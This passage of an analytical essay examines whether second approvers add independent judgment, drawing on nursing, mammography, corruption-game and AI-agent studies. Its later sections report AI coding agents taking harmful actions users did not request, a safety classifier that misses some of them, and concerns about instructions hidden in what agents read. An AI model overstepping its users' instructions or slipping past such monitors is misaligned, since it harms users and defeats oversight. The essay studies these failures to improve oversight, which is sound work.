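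## Independence: whether a second approver adds a second judgment

A company that requires two approvals for a large payment wants the second approver to catch what the first one misses. Separation of duties ensures only that they are different people. Their checks are independent, in the statistical sense, if the second person is no more likely to miss a fault when the first person has missed it:

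P(second misses | first misses) = P(second misses)

Hospitals and inspection researchers call a check independent when the second person makes it without seeing the first person's result, and primed when the second person has already seen or heard that result. Independent checking in this sense helps bring about statistical independence but can't guarantee it. Citibank's three reviewers could have worked in separate rooms and still approved the Revlon payment, because they held the same wrong belief about the software.

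### What dependence costs

Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, gives the standard arithmetic. If one checker catches 70% of faults, adding a second, equally good and fully independent checker reduces the share missed from 30% to 9% (0.3 × 0.3), so the pair catches 91%. A third such checker would raise the share caught to 97.3%.

Now suppose the second checker catches only a fifth of the faults that the first one missed. The pair misses 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% and catches 76%, so the second salary buys six percentage points instead of 21. In general, if the first checker catches a share p of all faults, and the second catches a share c of those the first missed, the pair catches

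p + (1 − p)c

A company can't find c by testing its accountants one at a time. In both columns below, each accountant catches 70 of 100 faulty payments.

| Of 100 faulty payments | Independent pair | Dependent pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both accountants catch | 49 | 64 |
| Only the first catches | 21 | 6 |
| Only the second catches | 21 | 6 |
| Both miss | 9 | 24 |
| The pair catches | 91 | 76 |

Two people's judgments can be dependent even if they never communicate, because some faults are hard for everyone to catch. Suppose each accountant catches 95% of the easy faults and 45% of the hard ones, and there are equally many of each, so each catches 70% overall. Working separately, the pair misses 0.05² = 0.25% of the easy faults and 0.55² = 30.25% of the hard ones. Together they catch about 85% of all faults, instead of the 91% that independent judgments would give. Hiding the first accountant's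 verdict from the second wouldn't recover the missing six points, but choosing a second accountant who finds different faults hard might.

### Two nurses, one check

Hospitals have used two-person checks for decades. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020) reports on 298 nurses who gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients on nine wards of a children's hospital. Observers noted how the nurses checked each dose. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' medical records to find errors.

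Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses primed their colleague in 3,296 cases (92.5%), did an incomplete check or none in 231 (6.5%), and checked independently in only 36 (1.0%). If the hospital had tested only whether two nurses completed the check, it would have found 93.5% compliance.

Errors were about as common with these required double-checks as without them. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check (odds ratio 0.89, 95% interval 0.65 to 1.21), but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to a 21% increase. Westbrook and colleagues conclude that primed checks brought no benefit over single checks, although a modest benefit remains possible. There were only 36 independent checks, too few to show whether they work better.

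Nurses could choose whether to have the other 1,577 doses double-checked, and they did so for 416. The odds of an error were 29% lower for the double-checked doses, and the errors in those doses had less potential for harm. Perhaps nurses asked for a check when they had a specific doubt, which gave the colleague something to look for, or perhaps more careful nurses asked more often. An observational study can't separate these explanations, but the result suggests that a check someone chooses to request differs from one that policy requires.

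Each double-check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, which helps explain why nurses shortened it. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's units, reports that priming emerged as a way to satisfy a rule that two registered nurses must sign for each dose. The study describes the resulting process as "performative at best". One nurse saw no point in repeating the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. The same reasoning applies when a pipeline reuses last month's approval for this month's rent.

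*Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of why nurses skip or shorten these checks and how hospitals might prevent it. The causes included interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medication rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that risk was low. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior's preparation. Training with reminders, regular feedback and barcode-based audits all improved adherence in some studies, but only four of the 14 tested such measures, and the evaluations were limited. Studies also often count a check as done if a record of it exists. A barcode system can confirm that two nurses scanned a dose, but more scans needn't mean that more nurses worked out the dose for themselves.

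*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a systematic review, found the same gap in the wider research on double-checking. Only three of its 13 studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent from primed checks. Of the three studies it rated good quality, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link and one measured only whether staff carried out the checks.

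Double-checking does somewhat better in simulations. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) found that two nurses identified more errors than one. *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection?* (2026), also a randomised simulation trial, specifically tested independent double-checking, which improved detection among experienced nurses but not among early-career ones, and took about five minutes longer per set of medicines. A plausible explanation is that two beginners who don't know the safe dose will both miss an overdose, even if they work separately. If so, a company would gain little by adding a second payment approver who knows as little about the supplier as the first.

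### Effort in the second position

Priming can weaken a check by leading the second person to adopt the first person's answer or to try less hard. Psychologists call it social loafing when people try less hard in a team than alone, for example by pulling less hard on a rope when others are pulling too. The effect tends to be stronger when nobody can identify individual contributions, when those contributions duplicate each other and when the partner is good at the task. At least the last two conditions apply to a second approver when most payments are correct.

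Cymek tested this with simulated mammograms. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which they had to distinguish from the letter F, and could sharpen only a small area at a time by moving the mouse over it. A tenth of the images contained an E. Some participants worked alone, and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a pair. Their computers weren't connected, so Cymek formed the pairs afterwards by combining individual participants' results.

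In the first experiment, with 60 participants, second inspectors could not see what their partners had marked. In the second, with 57, they saw marks that supposedly came from their partner but that Cymek had scripted. The marks were correct for the first three blocks of 80 images. In the last block, none of the nine targets was marked, as if a reliable colleague had become tired.

| Average targets found, out of nine | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair |
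|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden (average of all blocks) | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Marks visible (last block) | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |

When the marks were hidden, inspectors did not loaf. Two independent people who found 4.47 and 4.10 targets on average would together find about 73% of the targets, and the actual pairs found 71%. When the marks were visible, second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors. But people working alone spent 7.6 seconds, not significantly different from the second inspectors' time, so the gap may have come largely from first inspectors trying harder because a partner would see their work.

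In both experiments, pairs found far more targets than individuals did, which is good evidence that a second check can help even when it is not blind. The comparison favours pairs, however, because together they spent about twice as long on each image, and no participant worked alone with double the time. The second experiment is also limited by its scripted marks. In the last block, second inspectors saw no marks regardless of what their partners had found, so they could not copy a particular partner's mistakes.

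Results from busier settings are less encouraging. In earlier experiments that Cymek summarises, participants did quality control for a simulated chemical plant alongside two other tasks. Those who saw the ratings of a highly reliable partner checked much less and missed more defects than people working alone, although the pairs still found more defects in total. In a study of people monitoring an automated system at the same time, pairs loafed so much that together they did not check significantly more of its decisions than one person did.

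### Rechecking a machine's work

A single accountant who reviews an agent's draft is already a second checker, and the draft has primed them. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, studied a similar arrangement with 42 students who looked for defects in images of circuit boards. One group worked alone, while the other received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked. The marks were correct for the first 240 images, but in the last 80 the robot missed five defects.

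People who rechecked the robot's work found an average of 3.3 of those five defects, and people working alone found 4.2. The rechecking group missed 34% of the defects, more than twice the 15% that the others missed. The evidence is modest because each person had only five defects to find, and the difference would fall just short of the usual significance threshold in a two-sided test.

The two groups spent equal time searching, uncovered equally large areas of the boards, and rated their own effort and responsibility similarly. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people working with the robot looked at the defects without fully processing them. If that is right, a gate that logs how long an accountant kept an invoice open would not detect the problem.

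The robot and a person together would still have caught about 98% of all the defects, compared with about 80% for people working alone, so adding a machine to a human inspector can be a clear improvement. But a company that already uses an agent pays the accountant to find the agent's mistakes, and people who worked with the robot were less likely to find the defects it missed.

### Second readers in breast screening

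Breast screening provides evidence from real work on a much larger scale. In England, two trained readers examine each woman's mammograms and decide whether to recall her for more tests. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed 1,119,191 cases from 43 centres. In about a third of these cases, the software hid the first reader's decision from the second.

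When the first reader wanted a recall, blinded second readers disagreed in 38.6% of cases and unblinded ones in 33.0%. When the first reader saw no reason for a recall, blinding made almost no difference to how often the second reader disagreed. Second readers thus seemed to follow the first only when the first wanted a recall. That is mildly good news for approval gates, where the main danger is a second approver who follows a mistaken approval. Cancer detection was similar, at 0.88% with blinding and 0.86% without. But the centres weren't randomly assigned to blinding. Each reader also examined at least 5,000 mammograms a year, so they may have been harder to sway than an accountant who approves payments between other tasks.

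The first reader's seniority also appears to influence whether the second reader agrees. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 Scottish cases in which second readers started blinded but could choose to look at the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. The study found no link between agreement and cancer detection, though its records didn't show which second readers had looked at the first opinion.

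A second reader who can't see the first reader's decision can catch cases the first one missed. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, which covers 99,013 mammograms, the first readers' decisions led to 616 cancer diagnoses. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 had cancer. They raised the number of cancers found by 13%, but also recalled 530 women who were not found to have cancer.

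### When two officials take a bribe

The evidence so far concerns honest mistakes, but the argument that separation of duties reduces fraud also assumes independence. If each official independently accepts a corrupt deal with probability p, a deal that requires two officials to agree goes through with probability p².

*Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab* (Schikora, 2011) tested this in a game with 192 participants. A briber could send money to an official, who could reject it, keep it and do nothing, or keep it and return a favour that harmed the public. In some groups one official decided alone, and in others two decided together. If the two disagreed twice, they could exchange messages for one minute. If they still disagreed, the honest option took effect, so either official could veto a corrupt deal.

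Lone officials completed 25% of the possible corrupt deals. If two officials each decided independently at that rate, they would complete about 6%. Pairs actually completed 47% when each received the full bribe and 42% when they had to share it. Schikora attributes the increase to pairs being better at seeing how cooperation with the briber would pay off over the ten rounds, and to the profit motive crowding out concern for the public.

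*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) likewise found more corruption among groups in both China and Germany, except among German women. By contrast, *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?* (Fan, Ying and colleagues, 2019) found that a second official significantly reduced corruption by making bribers less certain of success, but this benefit disappeared when an intermediary knew the lowest bribe the officials would take.

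These are games with small stakes, and in Schikora's version both officials profited from every deal, which an ordinary approver wouldn't, so they don't show that four-eyes rules cause corruption in companies. They do show that a veto protects the public only if someone is willing to use it, and that two people may stop acting as separate safeguards after a short conversation.

### The two-person rule in the AI Act

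Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act will soon require a second human judgment for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in camera footage to a database. In the European Commission's text, nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. That exception could cover many of the cases where a false match would do the most harm.

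The word "separately" could mean that neither person knows the other's conclusion, or only that each one confirms the match individually. *Recital 73*, which explains the rule's purpose but isn't binding, suggests the second, weaker reading. It allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and warns against unnecessary burdens or delays. It also says that automatically recording the separate verifications in the system's logs could be sufficient.

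Such logs would show that two people confirmed the match, just as hospital records show two nurses' signatures. Neither text requires the system to hide the first person's answer from the second. Both people will also normally know which match the software proposed, so that proposal will have primed them both even if they never speak to each other. An organisation that wants the rule to reduce errors should therefore adopt the stronger reading voluntarily.

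### What a process model can enforce

A model can require more than two names. Suppose Ben and Caro must both approve each large payment. The modeller can add the rule that the system doesn't show Caro Ben's verdict until Caro has decided:

¬shown W decided

This rule is easy to check but leaves a gap. If the pipeline asks for Caro's approval only after Ben has approved, Caro can infer Ben's verdict from the request itself. That can influence Caro's judgment even though the screen shows nothing about Ben and the rule is satisfied. Any chain of approvals that stops at the first rejection has this flaw.

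A stronger property compares two runs. Let r and r′ be runs that are identical up to Ben's verdict, which is "approve" in r and "reject" in r′. Everything the system presents to Caro before Caro decides must then be the same in both:

view(r) = view(r′)

Coverage and binding can be checked one run at a time, but independence can fail even if each run looks harmless by itself. The pipeline can satisfy it by sending the payment to Ben and Caro at the same time, or by sending it to Caro whatever Ben decides. In either case, it must compare the verdicts only when it has both. The modeller has to include every channel through which the software might reveal Ben's verdict, such as notifications, comments and a status column that changes to "1 of 2 approved".

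The same technique can hide the agent's answer from a reviewer. If Ben and Caro can't see each other's decisions but both see the agent's draft, a plausible wrong account number could mislead them both. Caro could instead type the account number from the invoice before seeing the draft, and ordinary code could compare her entry with the agent's.

Blinding causes delays and extra work. If Ben and Caro each wrongly reject 2% of good payments and their errors are independent, the pair will hold up almost 4% of them. The pipeline needs a rule for disagreements, and probably a third person to settle them. In the Scottish data, a 0.1 drop in the readers' agreement score was associated with a rise of 0.9 percentage points in the share of cases needing a third reader. A team that was just large enough to cover absences may now be too small.

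People can also get around the blinding. Ben can message Caro, or they can discuss a supplier over lunch. In the English screening centres, second readers could turn off the blinding in the software or find the first opinion in the paper notes, although Cooper and colleagues think time pressure made looking in the notes rare. A process model can forbid an off switch in the software, but it can't prevent people from reading paper notes or talking to each other. It also can't remove a misconception that Ben and Caro both brought to the job.

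If the company tries to measure dependence from its own records, it can underestimate how many faults both reviewers missed. Suppose it investigates every rejected payment and counts the faults that both reviewers caught, those that only the first caught, and those that only the second caught. If the reviewers are independent, it can estimate how many faults both missed by multiplying the two single-reviewer counts and dividing by the number both caught. For the independent pair in the table above, that gives 21 × 21 / 49 = 9, which is correct. For the dependent pair it gives 6 × 6 / 64, or about 0.6, so the company would conclude that both accountants had missed almost nothing, when they had missed 24 faulty payments.

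## Attention: how reviewers behave when approvals are frequent

Ben and Caro can both miss a faulty payment because they share a wrong belief about it, but they can also miss it because neither is paying attention when the request arrives. The fourth premise is that whoever approves an action has examined and judged it. Evidence for this premise has to come from experiments, surveys and usage records, and much of that evidence concerns coding agents.

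### Bias, habituation and fatigue

Suppose an accountant has 200 draft payments to approve in a day, and the 150th has a wrong account number. Automation bias could lead the accountant to approve it, because someone who trusts the agent sees little reason to check the number against the invoice. Researchers first described this bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. The bias depends on how much the accountant trusts the agent, so it can affect the first payment as much as the 150th.

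Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. After 149 nearly identical screens, the accountant may hardly take in the next one, even if they don't trust the agent much. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites research on security warnings in which repeated exposure reduced attention.

Fatigue comes from sustained effort. A tired accountant may notice that a number looks odd and not bother to open the invoice. A break should reduce fatigue, but it won't make the approval screen any less familiar.

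The phrase "approval fatigue" covers both habituation and fatigue. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, use it to describe users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Habituation and fatigue need different remedies. Shorter shifts should reduce fatigue, and a different screen for unusual payments might counter habituation, but neither helps much if an accountant simply believes the agent is right.

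### Deliberately wrong advice

In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional help from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received ChatGPT's ordinary recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of participants consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

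*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases where the advice was altered, the loss on those was about 28 points.

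The trial compares wrong advice with right advice, so part of the difference may come from right advice helping rather than wrong advice hurting. An experiment needs a group with no AI to show whether wrong advice leaves people worse off than working alone. Shaw and Nave included one in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which reports three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants solved reasoning puzzles, and those with AI could consult an assistant whose accuracy the researchers secretly varied. In the first experiment, people with the assistant scored 25 points higher on accuracy than people without AI when it was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after errors, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence of a careful check.

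PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that participants rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, up from 20%, when they were paid for correct answers and given feedback. They still accepted most of the faulty advice.

Feedback seems to be especially important. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. Participants who learned the correct answer after each conversation went on to follow the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the always-right one 38%. The questions were hard (people averaged 47% with two options),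 so participants had little knowledge to check the advice against. An accountant with the original invoice is better able to check a payment, but seldom hears whether an approved payment was correct unless a supplier complains weeks later.

Expertise offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

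### One dangerous command among routine prompts

In those experiments, people were asking for help with a problem. At an approval gate, the request usually interrupts a reviewer who has other work to do. The largest test of that situation comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. In manual mode, the agent stops for permission before most commands. In "auto mode", a second AI model, the classifier, checks the commands instead and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026) announced that new sessions on most individual and team plans would start in auto mode, and cited this test as part of the justification.

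A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then compared the testers' decisions with auto mode's decisions on the same commands.

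The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. The remaining cells of the table were calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
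| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

By these numbers, requiring both the classifier and a person to approve each command would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%. The person would stop six commands that the classifier missed, about 0.6 percentage points. Adding the classifier to a person's review would raise the share stopped from 13.6% to 89.6%.

Human review added less to the classifier than even the testers' 13.6% catch rate for dangerous commands would suggest. If the two checks were independent, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. They refused only six (5.2%), compared with 14.6% of those the classifier blocked, probably because some commands were hard for both to recognize as dangerous. Assuming independence would therefore underestimate how many dangerous commands both checks missed. The classifier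 alone caught 800, testers alone caught 6, and both caught 137, which gives an estimate of 800 × 6 / 137, or about 35 joint misses. The actual number was 110.

Nobody in the study worked alongside the classifier, so the table combines two separate sets of decisions. Testers might have tried less hard if they knew that software would also check each command, or harder if they saw only a few doubtful commands.

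Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like habituation or fatigue, but the study can't separate the two because prompt count and time worked rise together. Each tester also met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Those who click fastest may have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, which could explain part of the decline.

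Whatever caused the decline, it doesn't explain most of the misses. About 83% of the dangerous commands got past the testers even early in a session, before they had much time to tire of the prompts. Perhaps they brought the habit of clicking "approve" from their ordinary work, or thought that only the coding task counted. On these figures, a company that only reduced the number of requests could hope to raise the share of dangerous commands its reviewers catch from 5% to 17%, which would still be a very poor safeguard.

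### What a 97% approval rate shows

Anthropic's usage data seem to support the same conclusion. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic argues that this rate suggests many users click through by reflex. An earlier Anthropic engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the rate at 93%.

A high approval rate alone can't establish that, because the rate depends on how many requests deserve rejection. Suppose two reviewers each receive 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, and each approves 970.

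| | Careful reviewer | Inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests rejected, out of 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Harmless requests rejected, out of 980 | 11 | 29 |
| Total rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Share of dangerous requests caught | 95% | 5% |

In general, if a share b of requests is dangerous, and the reviewer rejects a share d of the dangerous ones and a share f of the harmless ones, then

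rejection rate = b·d + (1 − b)·f

A 3% rejection rate combines rejections of dangerous and safe requests, so it doesn't show what share of the dangerous ones reviewers catch. If one request in a thousand is dangerous, reviewers could be catching all of them or none. A perfect reviewer would then approve 99.9% of requests, more than the 97% that Claude Code's users approve. A 97% approval rate is evidence of poor reviewing only if dangerous requests are common. If one in ten were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected 3% of all requests could catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones. Anthropic thinks most prompts are for safe, routine commands, so the 97% is compatible with both excellent reviewing and almost none. The tester study is much stronger evidence, because the vendor planted a known fault in every session and could count how many people caught it.

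A low approval rate isn't evidence of good judgment either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time, participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which lowered accuracy from the AI's 75% to about 64%. How the advice was presented changed how often participants followed it, but not how well they told good advice from bad.

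Anthropic also points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that they don't say yes to everything. But a user may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so plans may deserve rejection more often than commands do. The contrast between plans and commands would be better evidence of inattention if someone had measured how many of the approved commands were mistakes.

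Users' settings are clearer evidence, because a person who switches off a prompt isn't reading it. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which are nearly equivalent because a Python program can do almost anything. 62% of users had used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

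These settings reduce the number of prompts users must attend to, but they also let some commands run without review. If a user has allowed all Python programs, a proof that every shell command passes through a prompt no longer holds for that session. Such rules also may not express what the user wants. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, and they advise against designing tools that treat it as a preference.

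### How far the tester study carries

The testers had little reason to care, because the code wasn't theirs and a bad command couldn't hurt them. Someone protecting a company's production database would presumably look harder and also know which commands made sense. The rewards in Shaw and Nave's experiments suggest that stakes can make a substantial difference. But the testers knew that someone was watching, and developers at work have deadlines and other tasks. The 13.6% figure could therefore be too low or too high for ordinary use, although it would have to be wrong by a very large factor for manual approval to look reliable.

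Anthropic sells Claude Code and was defending a new default, so it had an interest in the result, and it also chose the commands. The post doesn't report how many different commands the testers saw, or how many harmless ones the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. The second number matters because software that blocked everything would have caught every harmful command. The earlier engineering post gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, so the classifier was not blocking most calls.

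In that earlier post, Anthropic also reports testing the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. A careful user has an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant. People in the tester study had little chance to use that advantage, since the dangerous command replaced a prompt in a project that wasn't theirs.

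Anthropic likewise writes in its engineering post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. In its August post, it still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. The study therefore shows how the classifier compares with a typical person clicking through prompts, but not with a careful reviewer.

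A second comparison in the August post is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, and people who choose manual approval may do riskier work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often harm occurs in either mode overall.

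In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's post, Simon Willison (2026) accepts that the classifier is better than constant requests for approval. He is concerned about the 11% of commands it missed, but mainly doubts Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. He wants more independent confirmation of that claim and prefers to keep dangerous tools and data away from the agent.

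None of the other tests of human approval repeats Anthropic's design. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's instructions. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analyses a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The table also includes a study by Hossain and colleagues, in which volunteers' results depended on how much the screen showed them.

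| Test | How common bad requests were | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 1,053 testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan: 34 people who approved every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| scalex.dev: over 40,000 runs of a game | Players were looking for threats | About two thirds |
| Hossain and colleagues: 80 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% to 75.8% |

People were far better at catching bad requests when these were common or when they knew they were supposed to find some, but the tests differ in too many other ways to prove that this was the reason. Yan's bad requests were also milder. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome and 30 of the 34 people approved. Excluding that action, the group refused about 68% of the bad requests. Still, in a real accounts department, as in Anthropic's test, nearly all requests are fine and nobody tells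 the reviewer when one isn't, and this similarity seems to matter most.

Yan's experiment also included a group in which a model passed routine actions and sent only doubtful ones to the participants. It sent ten of the 18 actions, including all seven that went too far, and the participants approved those seven 46.1% of the time. Having fewer requests did not make them noticeably more careful than participants who decided on all 18, although a session with about two minutes of decisions is too short to tire anyone.

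### Careful people who approve without looking

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that inattentive approvals come from careless people, a problem a company could address by choosing its reviewers better. In its survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest.

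The behaviour is less general than the headline figure suggests. For any single kind of action, the share of developers who approved without close review ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services. Developers seem to look harder where they see more danger. But those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve something without close review (70%, against 43% of those who hadn't), and the association remained after adjusting for how much they used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported more such approvals than others for six of the seven kinds of action. These are self-reports from a non-random sample, so they show associations, not causes, but they make it hard to believe that a warning about the risks would be enough.

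Some of these developers may be supervising by interrupting the agent instead of approving each action. Wu and colleagues cite Claude Code records in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In Baum and Laux's terms, they had moved from a gate to a switch. That may be a sensible use of attention when work is easy to undo, but not when it is hard to undo, as with a bank transfer.

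The prompts are also partly to blame. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) observes that most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, approvals that gave the user too little information contributed to 31 of its 290 reports of damaged files. For example, a prompt to run "setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the file contains, and the prompt doesn't show that code. Poor information is a less convincing excuse in Anthropic's case, because by its own account the commands were clearly dangerous. In ordinary use, though, it is hard to tell whether a reviewer didn't read the prompt or the prompt had too little information to be useful.

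Even a reviewer who examines the available evidence can check the wrong thing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents whose work contained hidden defects. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but didn't produce the evidence that would have exposed the defects, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. Similarly, an accountant who checks the total on every invoice, but never the account number, would leave a record of diligent work and still approve a payment to a fraudster.

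## Models that include the reviewer

A modeller doesn't have to leave the reviewer out. A process model can include a description of the accountant alongside the pipeline, and a program can then prove something about the two together. Such a proof yields a conditional guarantee:

if the reviewer behaves as described, the system is safe with probability at least q

The guarantees for coverage and binding also rest on assumptions, for example that only the adapter holds the bank's password. Engineers can build the software so that this assumption holds, but they can't ensure that an accountant behaves as the model assumes.

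Suppose the description is a single number d, the probability that the accountant catches each faulty payment, independently of the others. If the pipeline pays nothing that the accountant rejects, the gate stops any one faulty payment with probability d. If 20 faulty payments arrive in a year, it stops all of them with probability d²⁰, which is 82% for d = 0.99 but only 12% for d = 0.9. This calculation is correct for any d, but it is difficult to know which d describes the accountant.

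### Describing the reviewer's task

One line of research describes what the person does, step by step, without using probabilities. *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* (Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass, 2011) presents a formal language for this called the Enhanced Operator Function Model. It breaks a person's task into activities and finally into single actions, with conditions for when each activity can start, repeat and end. A program translates this description into input for a model checker, where it becomes part of a larger model. Bolton and colleagues use the example of a driver using cruise control. Their larger model also includes the driver's goals and surroundings, and they use it to analyse a potentially hazardous situation.

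In the invoice pipeline, the accountant might open the invoice, compare the account number, compare the amount and then decide whether to approve the payment. If the accountant always does this correctly, a model checker can prove that no payment goes to an account other than the one on the invoice. That proof is of little use, because it assumes that the failures that matter never happen.

Bolton and Bass make the method more useful in *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models* with a program that takes a description of correct behaviour and automatically adds errors in which the person misapplies their knowledge of when to do each step. The accountant might treat the account number as already checked. The model checker would then return a run in which the agent drafts a payment to the wrong account, the accountant approves it without comparing the account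 numbers, and the money goes out. If the company adds ordinary code that compares the account with its supplier records, the same lapse no longer causes a wrong payment unless the records are also wrong.

This kind of analysis might have helped Citibank. A model of the Revlon payment that included Flexcube's real behaviour could have shown that leaving two of the three fields empty would send the principal out of the bank, and that the checker and the approver could both miss the error. The program could have tested that omission without anyone knowing what the three employees believed about the fields. But a modeller who shared their belief would have built the same mistake into the model.

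Including people also makes models larger. If each of ten human steps can go right or wrong, there are 1,024 combinations before counting anything the software does. *Improving the scalability of formal human–automation interaction verification analyses* (Bolton, Zheng and colleagues, 2016) describes the earlier translation method as extremely inefficient in its use of states and works on reducing that inefficiency.

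A more basic limit is that this analysis shows which lapses are dangerous but not how often they happen. A model checker treats an accountant who skips the comparison once in ten years the same as one who skips it every afternoon.

### Putting a number on dependence

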